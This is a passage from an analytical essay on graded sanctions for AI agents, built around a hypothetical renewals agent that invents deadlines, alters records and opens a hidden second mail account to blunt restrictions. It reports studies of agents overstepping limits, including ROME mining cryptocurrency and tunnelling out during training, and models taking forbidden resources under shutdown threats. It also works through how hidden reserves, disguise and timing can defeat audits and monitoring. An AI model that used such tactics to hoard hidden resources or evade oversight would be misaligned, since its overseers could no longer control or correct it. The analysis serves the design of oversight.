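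Demotion also could not have discouraged cheating in this simulator, because the agent's probability of trying to claim a success it did not achieve depends on how closely the system checks the task and how easy the task is to check, not on the agent's authority. False claims rose from 11.5% to 14.9% of all claimed successes when Su removed the ladder, but the agent also failed more often without it, so it had more failures to misreport. Su's small experiment with real language models did not test demotion either.

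Su also gives a theorem on when the threat of losing a continuing relationship can sustain effort. The principal permanently ends all bonuses after one verified failure, and the agent works hard if it cares enough about the future. The proof assumes that an agent that works hard collects its bonus in every period, but hard work sometimes fails. An agent that succeeded nine times in ten, with every failure verified, would lose its bonuses after ten tasks on average and then have no reason to try.

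### A fixed loss to divide

The renewals agent can lose at most its 10 renewals a day, however many levels a ladder has. The company can only decide how to divide that loss among successive offences. The table shows the expected loss for each further offence when five days are left and half of offences are detected.

| Renewals a day at each step | First offence | After one demotion | After two demotions | Loss from one false alarm at the top |
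|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 25 | Nothing left | Nothing left | 50 |
| 10, 4, 1, 0 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 10, 9, 6, 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 5 |

Every row adds up to 25. A company that removes most of the agent's freedom at once can deter a first offence worth 6 renewals. After two demotions, though, the agent has only 5 renewals left to lose, so the company cannot deter another offence of that value at any rate of detection. Better detection can help one step earlier, when an agent at 4 renewals a day would lose 15 by dropping to 1. That threat would deter an offence worth 6 if the company caught two in five such offences.

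Ostrom's villages instead began with a token penalty and kept banishment for last. On the ladder that starts with a loss of one renewal a day, an agent that stood to gain 6 renewals by offending would do so until the company first caught it, and then stop. This ladder is poor at preventing a first offence, but a false alarm loses only 5 renewals, compared with 50 under immediate suspension.

### Shrinking the job or withdrawing discretion

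Economic theorists have studied penalties that shrink an agent's job and penalties that narrow its choices. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) studies an agent who can make rare but very large losses less likely through efforts that the principal cannot see. Their examples in *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (2008) include a hospital that takes steps against medical errors. The agent could never pay for the full damage, so fines alone are not a sufficient deterrent. In the best contract, the firm grows only after a long enough period without losses, and the agent is paid only if the good performance continues. A loss stops the pay, further losses stop the growth, and the firm shrinks if enough losses accumulate.

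Money still matters in this model because the agent works in the hope of pay. But the order of the steps carries over to an AI agent. The principal withholds something extra before it cuts into the existing job.

Reducing the scale of an agent's job also has an advantage over requiring approval, because it reduces what the agent can gain by cheating as well as what it has to lose. If the company halves the agent's customers, so that it renews 5 a day and the shortcut brings 3, requiring approval would reduce its renewals from 5 a day to 2. With five days left, the agent would risk an expected loss of 7.5 renewals to gain 3, the same ratio as the 15 for 6 it faced before. This advantage disappears if the gain from an offence does not shrink with the job. If altering the database still brought 12 renewals, halving the customers twice would reduce the expected loss from suspension to about 6,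 which is less than the gain.

*Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) studies a model without pay. The principal has the formal right to choose projects, but only the agent knows which projects are available, and the agent's preferences differ from the principal's. The principal can reward the agent by letting it choose and punish it by taking the choice back. This reward and punishment rely on a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces and that lasts because each side gains from keeping it.

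This way of governing tends to stop working over time. According to Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power*, which describes the same research, a manager who cannot reward people with money will eventually give them either full discretion or none. The manager keeps promises to reward good work, and can do so only by giving more discretion. At either extreme, the ladder no longer works as a sanction. An agent without discretion has none to lose, and if an agent has earned lasting discretion, the principal can withdraw it only by breaking its word. Firms in the model of Biais and colleagues can also end at an extreme, shrinking to nothing or growing without limit. A ten-day task is too short for either process to reach an extreme, but a personal agent might work for long enough if it runs for years.

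### Earning permissions back

A demoted agent has more to lose from further misconduct if it can regain its permissions. Suppose the company catches the renewals agent on day five, requires approval from day six, and lifts the requirement after two clean days. On day six, the agent could gain 12 renewals by altering the database, with a one-half chance of being suspended that evening. If the approval requirement were permanent, the agent would risk the 16 renewals it could still make over the last four days, an expected loss of 8, and would alter the database. If the requirement can be lifted, the agent risks 4 renewals on day seven and 30 over the following three days, an expected loss of 17, and leaves the database alone.

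The promise also weakens the original threat, because the approval requirement now lasts only two days. If the company detects an offence on day five, the agent loses 12 renewals. The expected loss is 6, which equals the gain from the shortcut. If the company lifted the requirement after one clean day, the agent would take the shortcut.

Harrington's model has the same tension. As Heyes notes, the best version of the scheme does not make reinstatement automatic, but if release is too rare, the prospect of it no longer induces the firm to comply. In the experiment's setting with a compliance cost of 200, a firm with a 90% chance of release complies only 31% of the time, because it soon returns to the trusted group and violates again. With a 25% chance, it complies 62% of the time. Below about 22%, it violates constantly.

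An agent that doubts the company's promise of release will behave as if release were rare. The company has some reason to break the promise, since its reviewers are already at work and it may still distrust the agent. It can make the promise more credible by building the release date into the harness, and it can do the same with the penalty.

Permanent demotion avoids the question but works badly when inspectors make mistakes. Greenberg's version of Harrington's scheme has a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm ever leaves. It can greatly reduce violations when inspections are perfect. However, Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually lands in the third group and the regulator has to inspect them all in every period. Su's ladder carries a similar risk because level 2 requires a record without incidents, and Su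 sets no date after which an old incident stops counting.

Reputation recovers more gradually. If each review counts for a fifth of the average, an agent with a reputation of 0.9 falls to 0.72 after a review score of zero. Two perfect reviews bring it back above the 0.8 that level 3 requires. In the simulation, reviews are 100 tasks apart, so this recovery takes 200 tasks. Su's system also guarantees each agent a base budget so that one failure does not leave it unable to work.

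A clean record under supervision may prove little, as with the agent that behaves well for nine days to keep its chance on day ten. The firm in Harrington's model complies while in the target group so that it can return to the trusted group and violate. A promotion system may also reward an agent whose violations went undetected.

The company can learn more by letting the agent send messages freely again before relaxing supervision. It could lift the restriction on day eight but have someone read nearly all the messages each evening. If these checks catch nine offences in ten, a shortcut on day eight would carry a 90% chance of losing 12 renewals, an expected loss of 10.8, compared with 6 under the usual checks. The agent would have its full output to lose and little chance of hiding an offence. Reviewers would have more to read, however, and even this threat would not deter a shortcut on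 day nine, when only 6 renewals remain at stake.

The company cannot restore some permissions itself. Su distinguishes the level that a principal grants from an agent's effective authority, which also depends on outside services. If the mail provider blocked the agent after the invented deadline, the penalty would last until the provider removed the block, even if the company lifted the approval requirement.

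## How the threat of restriction rewards hidden resources

An agent that expects a restriction can prepare for it. Suppose the renewals agent opens a second mail account that no reviewer reads. While the agent can send freely from its main account, the second one is useless, because the agent already works as fast as it can. When messages from the main account need approval, the second account adds 3 renewals a day to the usual 4. The second account is a hidden reserve, meaning resources or access that an agent keeps without its principal's knowledge and beyond the reach of a restriction.

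The account is useful to the agent only because the company threatens to restrict its agents. It also weakens that threat, because an agent with the account loses 3 renewals instead of 6 during a day under approval. The forbidden shortcut still brings 6 extra renewals and has a one-half chance of being detected.

| Day of the shortcut | Expected cost without the account | Expected cost with the account | What the account is worth to the agent |
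|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the account, the threat deters the agent only through day six, rather than day eight. On days five and six the agent declines the shortcut with or without the account, so the account gains it nothing. On days seven and eight the account makes the shortcut worth taking, and on day nine it reduces the penalty for a shortcut the agent would have taken anyway. A company that doesn't know about the account will keep relying on the threat on days seven and eight, when it no longer works. To restore deterrence, the company would have to catch two offences in three on day seven and every offence on day eight.

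An agent that never breaks any other rule also gains from a hidden account. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company will wrongly restrict it after day two. If that happens, the account saves the agent 3 renewals on each of the eight remaining days, so the account is worth 2.4 renewals, more than it is worth to an agent with a chance to take the shortcut on day seven or nine. A company that finds a hidden account therefore cannot conclude that the agent was planning an offence. Either agent would have to hide the account, because the company would include any account it knew about in a restriction.

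### Why a reserve is worth more when resources are scarce

Let $V(x)$ be the results an agent can expect with resources $x$. The agent has $F$ when it is free and $R$ under restriction, and the probability of restriction is $q$. A reserve $h$ is then worth

$$(1-q)\big[V(F+h)-V(F)\big]+q\big[V(R+h)-V(R)\big]$$

A higher $q$ makes the reserve more valuable if the second bracket is larger than the first, that is, if the reserve is worth more to the agent when it has fewer resources. This holds for anything with diminishing returns. For the second mail account, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 24 over eight days, and a tenth of 24 is 2.4.

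Instrumental convergence is the argument that resources help with most goals, which would give an agent a reason to acquire them even without a threat of restriction. The threat adds a reason to hold resources that the agent would otherwise have no use for.

The condition fails when the reserve works only in combination with what the company takes away. An agent can use a hidden list of customer addresses only if it can send mail, so the threat of losing all access to mail makes the list less worth collecting. A company can exploit this by restricting whatever the likely reserves depend on. If the agent needs the company's contract system to complete any renewal, closing that system makes a second mail account useless. It also stops all the agent's work, so it is a much heavier restriction than requiring approval.

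A fixed target can also break the condition. An agent that needs 60 renewals will finish with only 40 if it works under approval from the first morning. A reserve that adds 1 renewal a day raises the total to 50, still short of the target, so the reserve is worthless against that restriction. A reserve that adds 3 a day raises the total to 70, which meets the target.

An agent's motive to hide resources also depends on what it values. An agent that values outcomes has no use for a reserve if other staff will make up the shortfall. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to keep a reserve in case of shutdown, but it does have a reason to keep one in case of restriction. If a company tries to deter this agent by threatening restriction instead of shutdown, it also gives the agent its first reason to hide resources. It is hard to deter the agent without creating this motive, because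 both effects come from the same expected loss.

Finally, the agent has to notice how much it has. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a standard agent loop, averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100. An agent this inattentive to its budget is unlikely to save in case of a cut. But agents do adapt when given information about their budgets. Su's permission ladder gives an agent a record of its level and budget, which would also show it what to protect against loss.

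### Secret savings, slack and avoidance

Contract theorists study a similar problem among workers who can save in secret. An employer who cannot see effort pays more after good results than after bad ones, which gives workers a reason to work hard. A worker with hidden savings has less reason to, because the savings can cover a period of low pay. The employer must then either widen the gap in pay or accept less effort.

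Managers do much the same with budgets. A manager who fears a cut after a bad quarter may ask for more than the department needs, or understate what it can produce, and keep the difference. Accountants call this budgetary slack, and it isn't always wasteful, because a department with something to spare can survive a shock. Similarly, a company may well want an agent to have a second email account in case its mail system fails near the deadline, as long as the company knows about the account and can close it.

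Savings and slack make a penalty hurt less, and an offender can also make the penalty less likely. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) models offenders who can spend resources on lowering their chance of being caught and fined, and concludes that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

For example, suppose that on day eight the renewals agent can alter contracts in the database for a gain of 12 renewals. By spending time worth 4 renewals, it can disguise the change and reduce the chance of detection from one half to one quarter. If the penalty is an approval requirement, the agent loses 12 renewals if caught, so the disguise would save an expected 3 and is not worth the time. If the company raises the penalty to suspension, the agent loses 20 if caught, so the disguise saves an expected 5 and is worth the time. The agent alters the contracts under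 either penalty, but the company catches it half as often under the heavier one.

Offenders give up productive work, among other things, to avoid penalties, as Parker (2007) emphasises in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*. If opening and maintaining a second mail account took time worth 3 renewals, an honest agent would do better without it, since the account is worth only 2.4. The insurance motive is therefore weak when a reserve takes much effort to build, and strongest when an agent can acquire one almost by accident, for instance by keeping a password it no longer needs.

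### Promotion on a clean record

A company might try to remove agents that secretly accumulate resources before it promotes the rest. Suppose that 20 of its 100 agents are secret accumulators. The company reviews its agents five times, removing every accumulator it catches, and then promotes those that remain. If each review catches 20% of the remaining accumulators, an average of 6.6 get through and make up 7.6% of the promoted agents. If each review catches only 5%, an average of 15.5 get through and make up 16%.

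In the first case the screening substantially reduces the share of accumulators, which was 20% at the start. But the accumulators that remain now have more authority and have had five review periods to build up their reserves. They are probably also better at hiding. Suppose that ten of the original twenty are careless, with a 35% chance of detection at each review, and the other ten are careful, with a 5% chance. The first review still catches 20% of them on average. After five reviews, accumulators are 10% of the promoted agents, and nearly nine in ten of them are the careful kind. A sixth review would catch only 9% of those left, less than half the rate a company would expect if it extrapolated from its first review.

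Accumulators can gain a further advantage if promotion also depends on results. An honest agent that the company wrongly restricts after day two finishes with 52 renewals, while an agent with the second mail account finishes with 76. If promotion requires at least 60 renewals and the company wrongly restricts one agent in ten, eight of the eighty honest agents miss promotion. None of the accumulators do, so their share of the promoted agents rises from 7.6% to 8.3%.

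All this assumes that the agents differ from one another in lasting ways. If the hundred are copies of one model, the twenty accumulators may have come across a spare account that the other eighty would have kept too. In that case, removing the copies that get caught does little good, and replacing them with fresh copies does none. The company has still learned that the model accumulates resources when it gets the chance, and it should reconsider what it lets every copy do.

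### What happened with ROME

In *Let It Flow* (2025), ROME's developers report the best-known case of an AI agent taking resources that nobody had given it. ROME is an open-source language model for programming and other work with tools. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. During this process, the agent diverted some of the graphics processors meant for training and used them to mine cryptocurrency. In what the developers call the most striking instance, it also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, of a kind that can weaken supervision.

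The developers learned of this early one morning, when the cloud provider's firewall reported a burst of security violations from their training servers. They had not noticed it in the training results. At first they suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, they compared the alert times with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent's logs showed it starting those steps.

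No prompt had asked for mining or outside connections, and the tasks did not need them. The developers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. This explanation is incomplete, because a behaviour is instrumental only if it serves a goal, and they don't identify one for the mining. In response, they built security training data, including tasks with hidden temptations and examples of how to complete them safely.

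The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the case as *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*. The entry does not independently confirm the case, because its text is AI-generated and justifies the listing with unrelated events, such as a lawsuit over a chatbot.

ROME acquired resources without its principals' knowledge, but the case is not evidence of an insurance motive. The developers mention no threat of restriction that the agent could have been preparing for. They do not report that it saved the mining proceeds or used them later, and they ran no comparison in which the agent faced a lower risk of restriction. The agent could have been following a habit learned from its training data or exploring largely at random. The processors were also a poor reserve, because the developers could have cut off access by stopping the servers.

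### Evaluations of resource-seeking

There seems to be no published test of whether the threat of restriction makes AI agents accumulate resources. The nearest comparison involves a threat of shutdown. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of an overloaded online service. A model could relieve the load by starting more copies of the service, and the researchers recorded how often it started more copies than the task required. In a second version, they forbade the model to use any of the cluster's resources. In a third, they kept the ban and warned the model that failure would lead to shutdown and replacement by another agent. They ran each version ten times.

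| Model | Excess copies, standard task | With resources forbidden | Forbidden, with a shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The threat increased overuse in one of four models, from no trials to two out of ten. The researchers see a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when survival is at stake, but the increase could easily be chance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had already reported this comparison, so the two publications should not count as separate evidence.

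Their other experiment comes closer to a threat of restriction, because an automated process kept scaling the service down. Claude Sonnet 4, which had never started too many copies in the first experiment, did so in 90% of trials. But the instructions told the model to keep its service continuously available despite the reductions. Starting extra copies was one way to do that, so the experiment cannot show whether the model was following instructions or guarding against further cuts.

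*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models ten system-administration tasks in a row and used another model to judge whether they took resources, privileges or precautions that the task did not need. In half of the runs, the models were warned that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. The judge flagged 2% of tasks with no warning, 1% with the termination warning alone, 2.14% with only a warning that the work would be reviewed for shortcuts, and 2.14% with both warnings.

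With 700 tasks in each condition, 2% and 1% are 14 and 7 tasks, too few to show that the threat reduced such behaviour, and they certainly don't show an increase. Claude Opus 4.6 often responded to the threat by returning to tasks it had failed and trying to fix them, openly stating that it wanted to get above 70%. A principal would want this effect, although the researchers classed it as self-preservation. The runs were also short, and an agent with only ten brief tasks ahead of it has little to protect.

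*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. The shortcuts included moving credits from another team's budget without permission, submitting work through an account with a higher quota, drawing on a restricted reserve, and leaving hidden notes for the model's future sessions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

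One version of each task blocked the approved procedure. Blocking it raised the number of runs with shortcuts from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Telling models that success was critical did not change the rate. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it 7.6 points less often if it did not help with the task. So some models take unauthorised resources when they can't finish otherwise, which suggests that a restriction already in force can provoke the conduct it was meant to punish.

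However, those models were making up for a shortage they already had. In one run, GLM-5.1 made its permitted savings, was still 500 credits short, and took the credits from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. The shortcut most like keeping a reserve was leaving hidden notes for later sessions, and the group of four tasks that included it produced only 13 of the 86 cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

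Studies of survival are less directly relevant. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested agents in a simulated world. When GPT-4o and another agent were both running out of energy, GPT-4o attacked the other agent for its energy in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Five other models never attacked. Seizing energy to avoid imminent death is different from saving resources in case of a future demotion, and one word in the prompt changed GPT-4o's behavior so much that it is hard to infer a stable motive.

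A direct test would offer an agent a spare resource that it has no use for while it keeps its permissions. In one group of runs, the agent would get no warning of restriction. In a second, it would be warned that its permissions might be restricted. In a third, it would get the same warning and also learn that any restriction would take away the spare resource. If the agent acquired the resource mainly in the second group, and told nobody, that would be evidence that it was insuring itself against restriction. If it also acquired the resource more often in the third group than in the first, that would suggest a more general reaction to threats.

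### Remedies and what they cost

An audit of holdings compares what an agent controls with what its principal granted. It can deter an agent from keeping hidden resources even if it usually misses them, because they insure the agent against only a small expected loss. Suppose the company audits the honest renewals agent at the end of day two. If it finds the second mail account, it closes the account and requires approval for the remaining eight days. Without the account, the agent expects to lose 4.8 renewals through wrongful restriction. With it, the agent expects to lose 2.4 if the audit misses the account and 48 if the audit finds it. A chance of discovery of just over 5% is enough to make the agent's expected loss greater with the account than without it.

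It is hard to decide what an agent should have. Azarm and colleagues had to revise their judge's instructions because it was too strict about what a task required, and even then human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 cases it flagged. Each such mistake would lose an honest agent 48 renewals and give other agents another reason to keep hidden resources in case they were wrongly restricted too. An audit also has to look beyond the agent's own reports. The ROME developers, for example, were first alerted by their firewall.

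Reserves are harder to keep when access expires. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a design for limiting what language-model agents can consume. Each step of a task gets its own account of credits, and unused credits return to a common pool after a check. An agent cannot get a second grant by restarting or changing its name. If the renewals agent's second mail account stopped working two days after a restriction began, a shortcut on day seven would again carry an expected loss of 6 renewals, and the threat would deter the agent for one more day.

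Expiry interrupts honest work too. When a request exceeds the limits in *Bounded Autonomy*, the system suspends ordinary execution rather than trimming the request. Credits that expire also give an agent a reason to use them while it can. Expiry only works on access that the company issues, so it would not close an account the agent had opened with an outside mail provider.

A guaranteed base budget, like the one in Su's system, removes the need for a reserve by making restriction less severe. Suppose the company lets a restricted agent send routine reminders without approval. The agent then still gets 7 renewals a day while restricted, and a second account would add nothing. The threat deters it only through day six, just as it would if the agent had the hidden account, but the company at least knows what the agent has.

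A quick appeal has a smaller downside. If the company lifts wrongful restrictions after two days, the second account is worth only 0.6 renewals to an honest agent, down from 2.4, while a guilty agent faces the same penalty as before. But someone has to hear the appeals, and guilty agents will appeal too.

Leniency for disclosure gives an agent a way to surrender a reserve it already has. The United States Environmental Protection Agency has offered firms such terms since 1995, under conditions described in *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008). A firm that finds a violation through its own checks must report it within 21 days and before the agency announces an inspection, and must normally correct it within 60 days. It then escapes the punitive part of the fine but still owes whatever it gained by breaking the rules. Repeated violations and those that cause serious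 harm do not qualify.

Stafford reports that Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed deterrence does not suffer if a firm that confesses pays, for certain, what it would have expected to pay by staying silent. An equivalent penalty is slightly too harsh to persuade an agent with a reserve to confess, because the agent would also lose the reserve's protection against wrongful restriction. If the audit on day two has a one-in-five chance of finding the second mail account, the expected penalty for silence is 9.6 renewals, equal to 1.6 days under approval. Counting the risk of wrongful restriction, the agent expects to lose 11.5 renewals if it stays silent, 13.4 if it confesses and works under approval for 1.6 days, and 10.2 if it confesses and works under approval for only one. It will therefore confess if the penalty is one day. Opening an account in order to confess would still be pointless,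 because an agent that never had one expects to lose only 4.8 renewals.

Robert Innes found that self-reporting can also reduce what offenders spend on avoiding detection. Stafford's results are more mixed. She started with Harrington's model, in which the regulator inspects known offenders more often, and added lighter future enforcement for firms that report themselves. In her model, firms looked harder for accidental violations and disclosed more of them, but their deliberate compliance could rise or fall because disclosure can replace obeying the rules. Early disclosures to the agency were mostly about reporting and record-keeping, and Stafford cites a suspicion that some firms report one violation to cover up others. An agent could likewise hand over an old password, earn lighter supervision, and keep the mail account.

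Agents may need an approved way to report a problem even more than they need leniency. In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked versions of three tasks with two Gemini models, which took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the models had an approved way to report that they were stuck, they took the shortcut in 4 of 18. But a reminder of the policy had the same effect, so the reporting channel may have worked mainly by drawing attention to the rule.

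The company can also punish concealment more heavily than the original offence. Suppose that after catching the shortcut it searches for reserves, has an even chance of finding the second mail account, and suspends the agent if it does. On day eight the agent's expected loss from the shortcut rises from 3 renewals to 6.5, which deters it again. But the heavier penalty also makes it worth hiding the account better, as Malik's argument would predict. If the agent could cut the chance of discovery to one in five by spending time worth 1 renewal, its total expected loss would be 5.4 renewals, and the shortcut would be worth taking again. A heavy penalty for concealment also discourages confession unless the company keeps its lenient terms open until the search begins.

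Suspending a shutdown-indifferent agent would weaken the deterrent, because the agent loses nothing while it is stopped. The search would reduce its expected loss on day eight from 3 renewals to 1.5. To deter this agent, the company has to close the account, keep the agent running and restrict it to 1 renewal a day. The expected loss is then 6 renewals, which just matches the gain from the shortcut.

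## Whether restrictions change what today's agents choose or only what they can do

The calculations so far describe an agent that foresees a restriction and weighs it against what it would gain from an offence. Today's agents are mostly language models, which may not reason this way. A company can't find out just by restricting some of its agents and seeing whether misconduct falls, because a restriction can reduce misconduct in four ways.

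Suppose 100 renewals agents each start a new batch of contracts every week. In the first week, 40 of them send customers an invented deadline. The company catches 20 of the 40 and requires approval for their messages. In the second week, invented deadlines from only 20 agents reach customers. The company may not have deterred any of them, because all 40 may have kept inventing deadlines while reviewers blocked the messages from the 20 that were caught. In that case the whole improvement is containment, and it will disappear when the company lifts the requirement.

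With deterrence, some of the 20 offenders the company missed would stop too, if they knew what had happened to the others. The 20 it caught would also behave after regaining their freedom, to keep it.

The company could instead replace the 20 with agents built on another model. This is selection, which improves the mix of agents without changing any of them, if the new ones differ from the old.

Finally, the developer could use the 20 cases to retrain the model, as ROME's developers did when they wrote new training tasks after discovering the cryptocurrency mining. Retraining may lead the agent to refuse the shortcut even when nobody threatens it, whereas an agent restrained only by the threat will take the shortcut once it believes the threat has gone.

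### What an agent must know and remember

A threat deters an agent only if the agent knows the rule and the penalty, expects the company to apply them, has a goal that the penalty will hinder when it arrives, and understands that the penalty depends on its own conduct.

| Condition | No memory between sessions | Persistent memory | One of many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule | Only if the harness states it every time | Can recall it | The company has to tell each copy |
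| Expects enforcement | Has only the statement to go on | Can compare the statement with past cases | Can learn from other copies' cases if the company shows them |
| Has a goal the penalty will hinder | Only during the session | Later too, if the goal lasts | May depend on whether it counts other copies' results |
| Connects conduct and penalty | Only during the session, or if a record explains the link | Yes, if it remembers the offence | Not if the company also restricts innocent copies |

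An agent without memory can't learn from a past restriction, though checks during a session can still deter it. If its next session begins with an approval requirement, that requirement looks to the agent like any other setting.

*Deliberative Curation*, the protocol for agents that share a knowledge base, treats sanctions as a deterrent for agents with memory and for operators who pay attention, and as containment for the rest. A rate limit slows a harmful agent whether or not the agent knows why. At the higher steps, the protocol notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and repair it. Agents can also look up their own standing, on the principle that not knowing about a sanction is no defence. That principle is reasonable for operators, but it does not deter an agent that has forgotten its suspension and so has no reason to look.

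The protocol is designed to keep faulty agents out of its system of graded sanctions. It treats random errors as a sign of malfunction, and systematic bias related to the quality of the content as a sign of intent. To contain an agent with a suspected fault without punishing it, the protocol puts it in quarantine, where its votes count for less and its record of offences grows only if the operator takes too long to repair it. The idea is sensible, but the simulation of the protocol, with 100 agents, never used the sanctions.

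Memory can also weaken the threat of restriction. Suppose a renewals agent starts by treating every detection rate for the company's checks as equally likely, so its estimate is one half. It then misquotes four prices by accident and nobody notices, which under Bayes' rule lowers its estimate to one in six. On day five, when restriction would lose the agent 30 renewals, it expects to lose 5 by taking the shortcut, which is less than the 6 it would gain, whereas an agent that forgot its mistakes would still expect to lose 15.

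If the company restricts all copies of an agent whenever it catches one, each copy may have little to lose by cheating. Suppose there are fifty copies, and each of the other forty-nine has a 5% chance of being caught on day five. The chance of a restriction is then 92% even if the fiftieth copy behaves. Its own shortcut raises that chance by only 4 percentage points, so it expects to lose about 1.2 renewals by cheating. The company can avoid this problem by restricting only the copy it catches. The joint penalty could still deter a copy that counts all the copies' renewals as its own, or one that reasons that the others will do whatever it does because they run the same software and face the same choice.

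### A threat in the prompt

Su, who designed the five-level permission ladder, sets three requirements for a real incentive. The first is contractibility, which means that the principal can set the incentive and the agent can see it before acting. The second is contingency, which means that the incentive depends on verified outcomes, because an agent that receives a bonus for reporting success will report it whether or not it succeeded. The third is consumption, which means that the incentive changes what the agent can do or what it gets. A permission that the software never ties to a tool fails the third requirement, because removing it has no effect on the agent.

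Su also gives a short proof that a sentence in a prompt can influence a payoff-maximizing agent only through what the agent believes. If two situations offer the agent the same options with the same payoffs, its best choice is the same in both, and the sentence changes neither the options nor the payoffs.

To test whether words alone would work, Su ran an experiment with two language models and 60 tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars or answering questions from documents. A program checked each answer. Of the two prompts, one was neutral and the other told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. Su combined each prompt with each of two ways of allocating resources and ran all 60 tasks under each of the four combinations, for 240 runs.

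With a small model and a fixed budget, verified success fell from 54 of 60 tasks to 52 under the threatening prompt, a drop of 3.3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about six times in ten (p = 0.62). The other allocation sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger computing budget, and retried any task whose first answer failed. All 60 tasks then succeeded under both prompts, at 4.8 times the cost, based on prices that Su assumed.

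Su concludes that the threat has no effect, but the data are too limited to support this. Agents almost always succeeded at three of the four kinds of task anyway, so nearly all the information comes from the fifteen scheduling tasks. With so few tasks, a real effect of several points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

The experiment also tested effort rather than misconduct. A threat can't improve the work of a model that already does its best on a scheduling problem, but it might still deter an agent from taking a shortcut, since that requires no extra ability. The tasks offered little opportunity to cheat except by falsely claiming success, which happened about once under the threatening prompt. Nobody withdrew a permission as a penalty, and no model had a later session in which losing one would have mattered. The result is therefore evidence that empty threats don't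 improve a model's work, but it provides little evidence about the effect of real ones.

### Punishment in a game of shared tokens

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), penalties actually took tokens from players in the game. Four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. In a second version, players see what the others contributed and can then punish them. Each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target.

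In the human studies that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised the average contribution in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Teo had Qwen 2.5 language models play the same game, and punishment lowered their contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment points received per token contributed |
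|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

One reason may be that, at three of the six sizes, the models mostly punished generous players (last column). Among the 1.5-billion-parameter models, each extra token a player contributed brought it 0.62 more punishment points, a loss of almost two tokens. A player trying to earn more would respond by contributing less.

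This can't be the whole explanation. Contributions fell most among the 3-billion-parameter models, where punishment was unrelated to how much a player contributed. The largest models did direct punishment at low contributors. For them, each extra token contributed avoided a quarter of a punishment point, which saved 0.75 tokens, slightly more than the 0.6 tokens it cost. Contributing more should have left a player better off on average, but contributions still fell a little.

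The prompts for the contribution decision, as Teo prints them, never mention punishment. A model saw what everyone had contributed and what it had earned itself, and would have had to infer from this that it could be punished. The models therefore probably didn't meet the first condition for deterrence, which is knowing that punishment may follow. They also belong to an older family, and the software counted any punishment decision it couldn't parse as zero. Teo's result is a good reason not to assume that language models will respond to sanctions as people do, but it doesn't show that they can't respond to a sanction they understand.

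Another of Teo's tests is relevant to the renewals agent, which cheats on day ten because no penalty can follow. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model that the current round was the last, it contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. A model like this might not take the shortcut on day ten, simply because it doesn't take into account that penalties are no longer possible. The company shouldn't count on this, because Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the final round.

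### Warnings, fines and suspensions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for deterrence. In its experiment, language models ran two firms that sold the same two goods and decided in each round how much of each good to produce. Earlier research had found that models in this position tend to divide the market, with each firm concentrating on one good, which weakens competition.

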